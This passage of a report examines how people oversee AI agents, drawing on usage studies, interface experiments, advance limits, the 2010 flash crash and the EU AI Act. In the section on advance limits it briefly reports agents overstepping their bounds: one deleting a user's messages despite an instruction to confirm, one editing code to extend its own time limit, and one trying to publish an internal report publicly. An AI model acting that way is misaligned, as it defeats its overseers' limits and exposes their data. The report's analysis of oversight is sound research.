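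Users also chose their own mode, and anyone following Anthropic's advice would use manual approval for high-stakes production work, where serious harm is most likely. Even with manual approval, a person did not always look at each command, because nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. The comparison agrees with the tester experiment, but only randomly assigning sessions to the two modes could show whether auto mode caused the difference.

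### Why experienced users interrupt more

The best evidence that people learn to anticipate an agent's mistakes may come from its most experienced users. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 sessions fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions, letting the agent take every action without asking permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the run instead of approving each action, perhaps with better instincts for when to step in.

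But interruptions could rise without anyone getting better at spotting trouble. Users who approve each action can object by refusing one, while those who auto-approve have to interrupt. Suppose people consistently interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in auto-approved sessions. If sessions are equally long, the move from 20% to 40% auto-approval would by itself raise interruptions from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide is unlikely, but rates of 3.75% and 10% would still explain almost a third of the rise.

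Longer turns could also explain it. Anthropic's study of expertise found that Claude typically took five actions per instruction from a novice at the task and 12 per instruction from an expert. If each action had a 1% chance of provoking an interruption, users would interrupt 4.9% of five-action turns and 11.4% of 12-action turns. Expertise at a task differs from experience with Claude Code, so this shows only that turn length could have a large enough effect.

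Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the default settings steer new users towards approving each action. The most experienced group were also unusually heavy users. Everyone in the data had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day.

People's reasons for interrupting Claude give Anthropic's interpretation some support. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, which sounds like contextual judgement. Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Developers in Wu's survey said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. Stopping an agent early on a wrong path is anticipation, but neither study recorded whether users stepped in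 before or after the mistake.

People seem to make most of their corrections after an agent has acted. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, usually once the turn was over. Such reactive supervision often works well enough in programming, where people can test code and fix it before release.

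Waiting for the agent to ask for help would have been a poor substitute for supervising it. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. In its own, larger sample, Anthropic had found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks.

### Predicting when people will step in

If people interrupt in response to recognisable cues, a model should be able to learn those cues. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. Participants could pause the agent or take over at any time.

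Users stepped in to correct errors, to help with awkward web pages, and to enforce preferences they had not mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some also anticipated mistakes, especially ones they could not undo, and stopped the agent before it made them. They did this particularly on tasks they had already repeated because of earlier errors, so their anticipation came from having watched the agent fail.

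Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each of the agent's steps, whether the user would intervene. The best model was right 85.3% of the time, the same as always predicting no intervention. The published scores imply that users intervened at 37 of the 251 test steps, and that the model predicted eight of these interventions and raised eight false alarms.

The models had only 1,247 steps to learn from, and today's much stronger models might do better. But some interventions may be hard for any model to predict, because they depend on something the user knows but the screenshots don't show, such as which toothpaste she likes.

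Guo and colleagues also built the predictions into a working agent, which asked for help when it expected the user to step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original agent. Only four had used both agents, and the ratings do not measure whether people caught more errors. An agent that usually asks at the right moment might discourage people from watching it, as the takeover alarm did with drivers.

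### Reading the log

People who check an agent's work after it finishes don't have to keep up with it, but they still miss a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

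In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 finished answers, 10 were wrong. In six cases, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

The second study compared different summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

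For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the log and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half with the original display and half with the new one.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
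| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display saved about 40 seconds when people found an error, though with so few participants this could also be due to chance. The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong, which could lead a supervisor to stop checking too soon.

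The researchers wrote the checklists and marked the evidence by hand, and software doing the same job would make its own mistakes. Participants could also search the web and spend about five minutes on each answer. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

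## Planning and setting limits before an agent acts

A supervisor has as much time to think before a run as she does when reading the log afterward, and before the run nothing has gone wrong yet. The machine's speed hardly matters at this stage, because a properly enforced limit blocks fast actions as well as slow ones. At PocketOS, an access token that could only manage web domains would have prevented the nine-second deletion without anyone having to notice the attempt.

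A supervisor can set a limit with only an idea of what could go wrong, without any early sign of trouble. Reviewing a plan is closer to anticipation, because a plan can contain such signs, for example a step that uses a password the task does not need.

### From a goal to a set of limits

Baum and colleagues work through this kind of supervision with the research-group leader whose agent handles her correspondence. Their account, with a plan review added, has six steps:

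1. She states the goal, which is to answer routine messages, arrange meetings and decline low-priority requests.
2. She sets permissions and forbids certain actions. The agent may send replies, for example, but may not share unpublished manuscripts.
3. She reviews the agent's plan, including how it will choose between requests for the same slot.
4. She defines when it must stop and ask, such as when a journalist requesting an interview is also a long-standing collaborator.
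5. She inspects what it did, looking for patterns as well as single mistakes.
6. She revises her instructions and lets it continue.

She needs the last two steps because she cannot write down everything she cares about. In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent has a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, though, it declines a disproportionate number of meetings with students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would object to this, but she never thought to write that students take priority. She discovers what is missing from her instructions by seeing what the agent does.

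Speed matters again at this point, because a bad rule keeps doing damage until somebody revises it:

wrong actions before inspection = actions per hour × share the rules get wrong × hours between inspections.

If an agent handles 40 items an hour and its rules get 1% of them wrong, it makes 16 mistakes in a 40-hour week. Ten such agents would make 160, so their supervisor would have to inspect their work every four hours to catch the problem after 16 mistakes.

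### Where advance limits fail

Baum and colleagues identify four points of failure. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The instructions are incomplete or unsuitable | She never says that students take priority |
| Translation | The system does not turn the instructions into something the agent can follow | The software reduces "protect confidential work" to a ban on files named "draft" |
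| Compliance | The agent does not do what the instructions require | It forwards a manuscript despite the ban |
| Inspection | Nobody properly checks the agent's actions against the instructions | She skims the log and misses the declined students |

A written instruction is weak protection against an agent that fails to comply. The safety researcher in Yan's account had told her agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted her messages anyway. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes tests of the AI Scientist, an agent that Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

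Limits are safer when the agent cannot change them. Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. But the limits easiest to enforce are not always the most important. Software can block emails to certain addresses, but it would struggle to enforce a ban on neglecting students, because no single email would violate that ban.

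Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that advance limits create an illusion of control. A company could keep a detailed rulebook and regular inspection records while its agents behaved exactly as they would have without them. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach does not prevent this, but argue that it makes the illusion easier to recognise.

Baum and colleagues require an agent's behaviour to change when its instructions change. The research-group leader could check this by replaying last week's messages in a test environment, with and without the instruction to favour students. If the agent declines as many students either way, the instruction is having no effect. This check covers only the instructions she thought to write, so it would not reveal errors that nobody foresaw. Baum and colleagues conclude that companies should postpone using a high-risk agent that cannot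 meet their conditions.

### How people use plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people engage with plans much more than with prompts.

But the 39% figure does not show that people reject the right plans. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans contain a serious flaw. Users who reject 39 plans might catch all 20 flawed ones and reject 19 sound ones. If they rejected 39 at random, they would catch only about eight flawed plans and reject 31 sound ones. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, or because reading it reminds them of a requirement they forgot to mention. And since a plan usually contains more to disagree with than a routine command, people might reject plans more often than commands even if they read both equally carefully.

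Interviews give a better idea of what people use plans for. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers, Microsoft. They found four forms of oversight:

- Control in advance includes configuring the agent, writing standing instructions and listing things it must never delete.
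- Co-planning means drafting a plan with the agent and dividing the task into small parts.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary.
- Review afterwards includes reading the code and running tests.

The developers put a lot of effort into co-planning because they would rather change a design than finished code. They rarely monitored agents in real time, perhaps because they mostly delegated small tasks that took a minute or less. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

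The developers found it hard to know how much detail a plan needed. One gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might just add T to the route, when the program needs a setting for how long the break lasts. An experienced programmer would infer this, but an agent might need to be told, and the developers could not always predict when.

When reviewing finished work, many of the developers trusted that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of reading all the code. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. This saves time, but an agent may depart from its plan when it meets an obstacle. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A reviewer would have had no reason to reject the original plan to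 use the internal drive. Plan review is therefore better at catching misunderstood tasks than improvised steps, which require enforced limits.

The interviews don't measure how common these habits are, and the developers interviewed were heavy users at mostly well-resourced companies. These developers may monitor more now that agents can work for hours on a single task.

People can also be careless about setting limits. Most Claude Code users who write rules to skip permission prompts make them very broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% of active command-line users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were almost as permissive, such as one allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A user who writes such a broad rule approves thousands of actions she has never seen, rather than the single action she would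 approve by clicking through a prompt. Other people never choose limits. One developer in the interviews said he just used the default settings, which in effect leaves the decision to the company that made the agent.

### How much the planner needs to know

A supervisor needs to understand a task to plan it well but may not need to be an expert. Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions used a model to identify who made each decision. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

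The model also rated each user's expertise at the task, which is different from skill at coding. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a Python script must enforce when reconciling the accounts.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
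| At least partial success in sessions that ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Verified success means the model judged that the user had achieved her aim and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or her explicit confirmation.

Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate level, probably because intermediate users know enough to state the goal, name the main constraints and recognise a bad result, while the agent supplies much of the technical detail. Further expertise would then help only when the task depends on something less obvious. The partial success rate also has little room to rise above 91%. Experts may take on harder tasks too, which would hide some of their advantage.

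Anthropic partly allowed for this by comparing sessions with the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value, and users from the same broad occupational group. But it did not randomly assign tasks to people, so other differences could still explain the results. The measures also overlap, because the model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify and counted passing tests as evidence of success. If novices and experts both succeeded 60% of the time, but firm evidence existed for a quarter of the novices' successes and half of the experts', verified success would be 15% for novices and 30% for experts.

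This is probably not the whole explanation, because partial success also rises with expertise and does not require firm evidence. But the model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert.

The study also cannot separate the effect of better planning from that of better correction during the work. In sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts, so part of the experts' advantage may come from recovering after a mistake. Researchers could isolate the effect of planning by briefing randomly chosen novices on the subject before they write their instructions, then leaving the agent to finish alone. They would also need to record any harm the agent did, since it can achieve the user's aim and still cause damage.

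### The five-second pause

Financial exchanges have long dealt with machines that act too fast for people to supervise step by step. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, major US share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of the official report by staff of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The group had set the algorithm to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The algorithm finished the sale in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the group had combined manual trading with algorithms that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

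In Baum and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of specification, because high trading volume did not mean there were enough buyers. High-speed traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but on balance bought only about 200. If this kind of trading raises volume from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, an algorithm selling 9% of that volume increases its sales from 4,500 to 9,000 a minute, even if there are no new buyers.

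At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. The price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. It had fallen 1.7% in the 15 seconds before the pause, which would have given a person very little time to understand the problem and stop trading. The exchange had decided in advance what would trigger a pause and how long it would last.

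The pause probably helped, but this is only one case, and prices might have recovered without it. CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that share prices kept falling after futures prices had stopped falling, but it had an interest in defending its safeguard. The regulators' report is better evidence. It shows that the mutual fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising, so the recovery did not depend on the sale ending.

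Other limits worked less well that day. Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a large enough fall, did not trigger. Many trading firms' own systems paused automatically so that staff could assess the situation. Some firms then withdrew from the market, while others traded by hand but could follow only some of the shares. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Each pause may have protected the firm that used it, but together the pauses made the shortage of buyers worse. Similarly, if a company's agents all stopped to ask for help at once, they could overwhelm its staff.

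In June 2010, the SEC revised the limits by approving rules that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Five seconds can interrupt a spiral of automated selling, but people need longer to decide what news means for prices.

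An exchange can pause trading without leaving a trade half-finished, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database might leave it unusable. The agent's instructions therefore also need to specify where it can safely stop.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the provisions quoted by Baum and colleagues, the people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that allow this oversight,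 while Article 26 requires the organisations using a system to assign oversight to competent people.

Many agents will fall outside these rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Their classification depends on whether they are part of certain regulated products or are intended for use in a listed area, such as the administration of justice or access to education. An agent that decides which students to admit would probably be high-risk, but one that answers a professor's email probably would not. The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

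Baum and colleagues argue that advance limits are compatible with Article 14 and may be necessary to oversee agents effectively, as the Article requires. For example, comparing an agent's logs with its instructions helps people monitor it, and with preset stopping conditions they know when to intervene. But advance limits would not be enough on their own, because the Article also requires that people be able to override and stop the system while it runs.

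It is less clear whether a provider could comply with the Act by offering a stop button and few advance limits. The button would let a person interrupt the agent, but it would have been little use against a nine-second deletion, so it is hard to see how such oversight could be effective. Baum and colleagues leave open whether using an agent that fails their conditions would break the law, because the answer depends on the risks in each case. Gardhouse and colleagues are more critical of the Act, concluding that its approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people.

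## Predicting where a general-purpose model will fail

To set useful limits, a supervisor needs some idea of what the machine will get wrong. A driver in traffic mostly has to predict other people, who often make mistakes she has made herself. People use general-purpose AI for a wide range of tasks, most of which nobody listed in advance, and its mistakes may not resemble human ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", though typing "3913 + 92 =" could produce the right answer. A supervisor who judged these models by what people find difficult would have no reason to check such an easy sum.

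### What one answer says about the next

People tend to judge a model as they would a new colleague, by watching it do a few things and guessing what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, argue that these guesses affect how well a model performs in practice, because people hand over the questions they expect it to get right. A benchmark, or standard test, scores every model on the same questions. Vafa and colleagues instead define performance as:

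Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)).

Here f is the model, x is a question, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term h(x | f) is the share of questions people give the model that are x, so the sum is the fraction of those questions that the model gets right. Improving a model raises t, but it can also change h, because people who are impressed by the model may give it harder or less suitable work.

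In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user asks the first model 30 questions, all arithmetic, and it gets them all right. She assumes that the second can do all of mathematics and asks it 30 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets 60 out of 90 right, or 67%, even though it can do everything the first model can. Compared with the first model, it gives her 30 more right answers and 30 wrong ones, so she is worse off only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her.

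Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible whenever one model can answer everything another can, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof does not show how often it happens, which depends on how people generalise. To study that generalisation, they collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles. For each judgement, a participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate.

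People did not change their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs likely to change them. People revised their estimates more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one. Some of their inferences were reasonable but wrong. For example, after seeing Llama-2 70B correctly track which positions three football players had swapped, people became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed.

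Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model on the judgements and used it to estimate how much people would trust eight models. A model scored well if people would trust it on questions it got right and doubt it on questions it got wrong. The table shows four of the eight. The percentages are how sure a person needs to be before she gives a model a question, and they rise with how serious a mistake would be.

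| Confidence needed | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they were very serious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and so do worse when the stakes are high.

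But the differences in the last row are tiny. At that threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly measures how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. Judging by the scores, people would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering such questions correctly. The scoring also gives GPT-4 almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. Suppose GPT-4 gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and people trust it on 63% of those, while Alpaca gets 60 wrong and people trust it on 61%. People would then wrongly trust GPT-4 about 13 times and Alpaca about 37 times. The result is therefore better evidence that GPT-4's mistakes were slightly harder to foresee than it is evidence that GPT-4 did more harm.

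These models date from 2023 or earlier, and each estimate of trust was based on a single previous answer. Vafa and colleagues expected people's inferences to change as they learned more about what models can do.

### Hard for people, hard for the model?

A supervisor who has never seen the model do a task can still ask how hard the task would be for a person. Zhou and colleagues tested whether this predicts failure in 32 models, the most advanced of which was GPT-4. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting data. The researchers scored each question from 0 to 100 by how many people would be expected to fail it.

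On average, models made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder. But almost no kind of task had an easy range where a model could be relied on. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 turbo mostly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

This pattern of improvement makes difficulty less useful as a cue. Suppose a model does 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones, and gets 5% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones wrong. A supervisor who checks only the hard tasks will cover 100 of the 125 errors. If a new version gets 5% of the hard tasks wrong and is no better at the easy ones, the same checks will cover only 25 of the 50 errors.

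Supervisors were also losing a visible sign of failure. Early models often gave no usable answer, but later ones gave plausible wrong answers instead, and GPT-4 almost never declined to answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, the participants often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could tell were hard. Most participants were not experts, so a specialist might have done better.

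The evidence on later models is mixed. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures in models from late 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but these anecdotes cannot show how common such failures were. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared models with people on logic problems. The models were right 86% of the time on problems that 18% of people solved, but 29% of the time on some that 46% solved. The first difference is statistically significant, but the second could easily be due to chance.

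Some failures on easy tasks have a recognisable cause. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed well-known puzzles so that the answers became trivial. Models that solved the originals often failed the easy versions, apparently because they had memorised the originals. A supervisor who judged by difficulty would not expect these failures, but one who knew about this weakness could watch for tasks that closely resemble well-known puzzles.

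In other cases, models and people struggle with the same things. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect led both to make similar mistakes. One small model, Gemma 4 12B, often matched individual participants' responses about as closely as participants matched one another's. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and small models on deliberately confusing computer code. Accuracy on each task had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 with people's accuracy for models trained to reason step by step, but almost none for models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions. A programmer's sense of what is confusing might therefore help her supervise one model but be useless with another.

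A weakness may also disappear before supervisors have learned to use it. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* repeated a reading test on which people and some older models made mistakes, and found that o1-mini and GPT-5 made none. SimpleBench is a set of trick questions meant to show where ordinary people still beat the best models. Its website lists scores of 83.7% for a group of nine people and 81.9% for Claude Fable, but its developers have crossed out the claim that people outperform every model tested.

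### Experts who knew what could be predicted

The most encouraging evidence for human foresight comes from scientists. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) turned experiments in physics, chemistry and biology into 405 prediction tasks. Each task was to predict an experiment's result from its description, as a multiple-choice answer, a short explanation or a number. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, too late for the models to have learned the results in training, and the models could not search the web.

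Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, took the test. A separate group of experts answered questions in their own subfields. Models and experts also rated how feasible each result was to predict without running the experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 14–26% | About 20% |
| Accuracy on tasks they rated least feasible | About 20% | About 5% |
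| Accuracy on tasks they rated most feasible | About 20% | About 80% |

The experts were no better than the models at predicting results, but much better at judging which predictions to trust. The models were more accurate on tasks that experts had rated more feasible or less difficult, while the models' own ratings were barely related to their accuracy. The experts therefore had information about the models' reliability that the models' ratings lacked. However, the rise from 5% to 80% was in the experts' own accuracy, and it does not show how steeply the models' accuracy rose.

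The experts could do this without understanding the models, because they were judging whether a result followed from established principles. When it did not, people and models were both likely to get it wrong. Unlike familiarity with one model's quirks, this kind of knowledge should remain useful when a company releases a new version.

However, an expert's feasibility rating helps predict only failures that come from the task itself. An expert who rates a task as very feasible will not expect a model to fail it, but models sometimes failed such tasks, often because they contradicted known facts or reasoned badly. Experts also cannot have given the top rating to more than about a fifth of the tasks, because 80% accuracy on those and at least 5% on the rest would then have put their overall accuracy above 20%. A laboratory that trusted models only on the top-rated tasks would still have to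 run most of its experiments.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All were overconfident, but most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. A supervisor who waits for an agent to report that it is struggling may therefore intervene too late.

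### Where the best models still go wrong

By late 2026, the best models rarely failed at simple tasks, so researchers had to look for failures deliberately. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* to be easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They started with questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and kept only those where a failure would seem absurd in such a capable model. The test therefore overstates how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks, but it is useful for finding failures that people would not expect.

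The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and checked whether each model was consistently right across the variants and on repeated tries. The top five averaged 86% on this measure, although they could solve every family when given four tries.

This makes the remaining failures hard to foresee. If a model usually counts mugs correctly, a supervisor can learn only that it sometimes gets the count wrong, and seeing it succeed once tells her little about the next attempt. *Beyond accuracy* ran 12 models three times each on a medical assessment task and found that several looked excellent on one run and failed completely on another. People in the survey by Vafa and colleagues had to guess from one answer how a model would do on a different question. With an inconsistent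 model, they could be wrong even about the same question asked again.

The failures do follow a pattern, however, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. Suppose a model does 1,000 tasks, a third of which involve pictures, and makes 30 mistakes, 22 of them on the picture tasks. Its error rate is then 6.6% on the picture tasks and 1.2% on the rest. A supervisor who checks only the picture tasks can cover nearly three-quarters of the mistakes with a third of the work. But she still has to check about 15 picture tasks for each mistake, because she doesn't know which ones the model will get wrong.

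### Are rarer errors easier to foresee?

If a model's few remaining errors all come from one known weakness, they are easier to foresee than many errors scattered across every kind of task. The concentration of errors in visual perception is an example. But developers can see the same pattern and train the next model to correct it, which would leave the errors that nobody can yet explain.

Rare errors also give a supervisor less to learn from. Intuition depends on practice with quick feedback, and much of the useful feedback comes from failures. If she reviews 50 tasks a day and the model gets 10% wrong, she will see 20 errors in four days. If it gets 0.5% wrong, that will take about 80 working days, and by then the company may have replaced the model. She is also losing a source of cues, because models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute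 (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

No study has followed the same supervisors as their models improved, so whether individual errors are becoming harder to foresee is partly a matter of judgement. They probably are, except where they cluster in a known weak spot. Even so, the total number of unforeseen errors can fall. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks and its supervisor foresees 60 of them, while a newer one makes ten and she foresees two. The errors she misses fall from 40 to eight, so her employer is better off with the newer model. But she now prevents two errors instead of 60, and her checks may take just as long. She would prevent as much harm as before only if those two errors were on average 30 times as harmful as the earlier 60, which is possible if the company has also given the newer model riskier work.

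## Comparing human and machine foresight

A supervisor's foresight helps only if she notices a problem before the machine detects it, or notices one the machine would miss. Suppose the first cue appears ten seconds before a collision becomes unavoidable. She notices it after two seconds and needs three more to respond, so she acts with five seconds left. If the machine acts with one second left, she is four seconds ahead of it. If a new version can detect the same cue and acts with seven seconds left, she is two seconds behind, even though her foresight has not changed.

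Most of the driving experiments used machines that anticipated very little, such as cruise control that followed the car ahead but did not account for a slow tractor in front of that car. Newer driving systems predict what other road users will do. Other AI systems forecast elections and wars, or predict which experiments will work, and researchers have compared these systems directly with people.

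### Models of a careful driver

Regulators use a simulated human driver to set the standard for how well an automated car should avoid danger. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), such a car must do at least as well as a competent and careful driver, and the regulation offers two models of what that driver would do. Engineers run a model through simulated situations, and a collision counts as preventable if the model driver avoids it.

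The regulation covers three types of situation: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes, or the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals something slower or stationary, as happened in San Antonio.

One model, from Japanese experts, assumes that a driver always takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. A car at 100 km/h covers about 32 metres in that total time. If another car cuts in, the model driver starts to react only once that car is clearly moving across. She would ignore the cue in He and colleagues' simulator, where drivers could see that a car was stuck behind a slow truck ten seconds before it signalled to pull out.

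The other, the fuzzy safety model, grades how unsafe the current gap and speeds are, so it can brake gently before the situation becomes critical. This is limited anticipation, because the model uses positions and speeds but not the reasons a car might pull out. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) adds that the results depend on how engineers describe each situation in numbers.

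The driverless taxi company Waymo has its own model, NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. As *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains, Waymo took the response times from real drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict arose. The model has the form:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time,

where ramp-up time is roughly how long the conflict takes to become obvious. Suppose a is 0.5 seconds and b is 0.5 (both figures are illustrative). If another car swerves and the danger is obvious within 0.4 seconds, the model driver responds after 0.7 seconds. If the car drifts across over three seconds, she responds after two, a second before the danger is obvious. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering a. It then compares the car with the model driver on how many collisions each has and how many would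 cause injury.

NIEON includes some anticipation, but only after a conflict has started, and the tests cover only conflicts that somebody else starts. A driver who drops back because the driver in the next lane seems impatient may avoid a conflict entirely, but the tests don't count this. The human data support NIEON as a description of how quickly attentive people react, but they don't measure how often attentive people avoid needing to react. A car that beats NIEON may therefore have better reactions than a person without having better foresight.

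In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), researchers from Waymo and Delft University of Technology later modelled a driver who keeps predicting how the scene could develop and chooses between manoeuvres accordingly. This is closer to how people think ahead. But they tested the model on emergencies, in which a car ahead braked or an oncoming car crossed into the lane, so it too provides little evidence about drivers who avoid emergencies in the first place.

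### What Waymo's operators prevented

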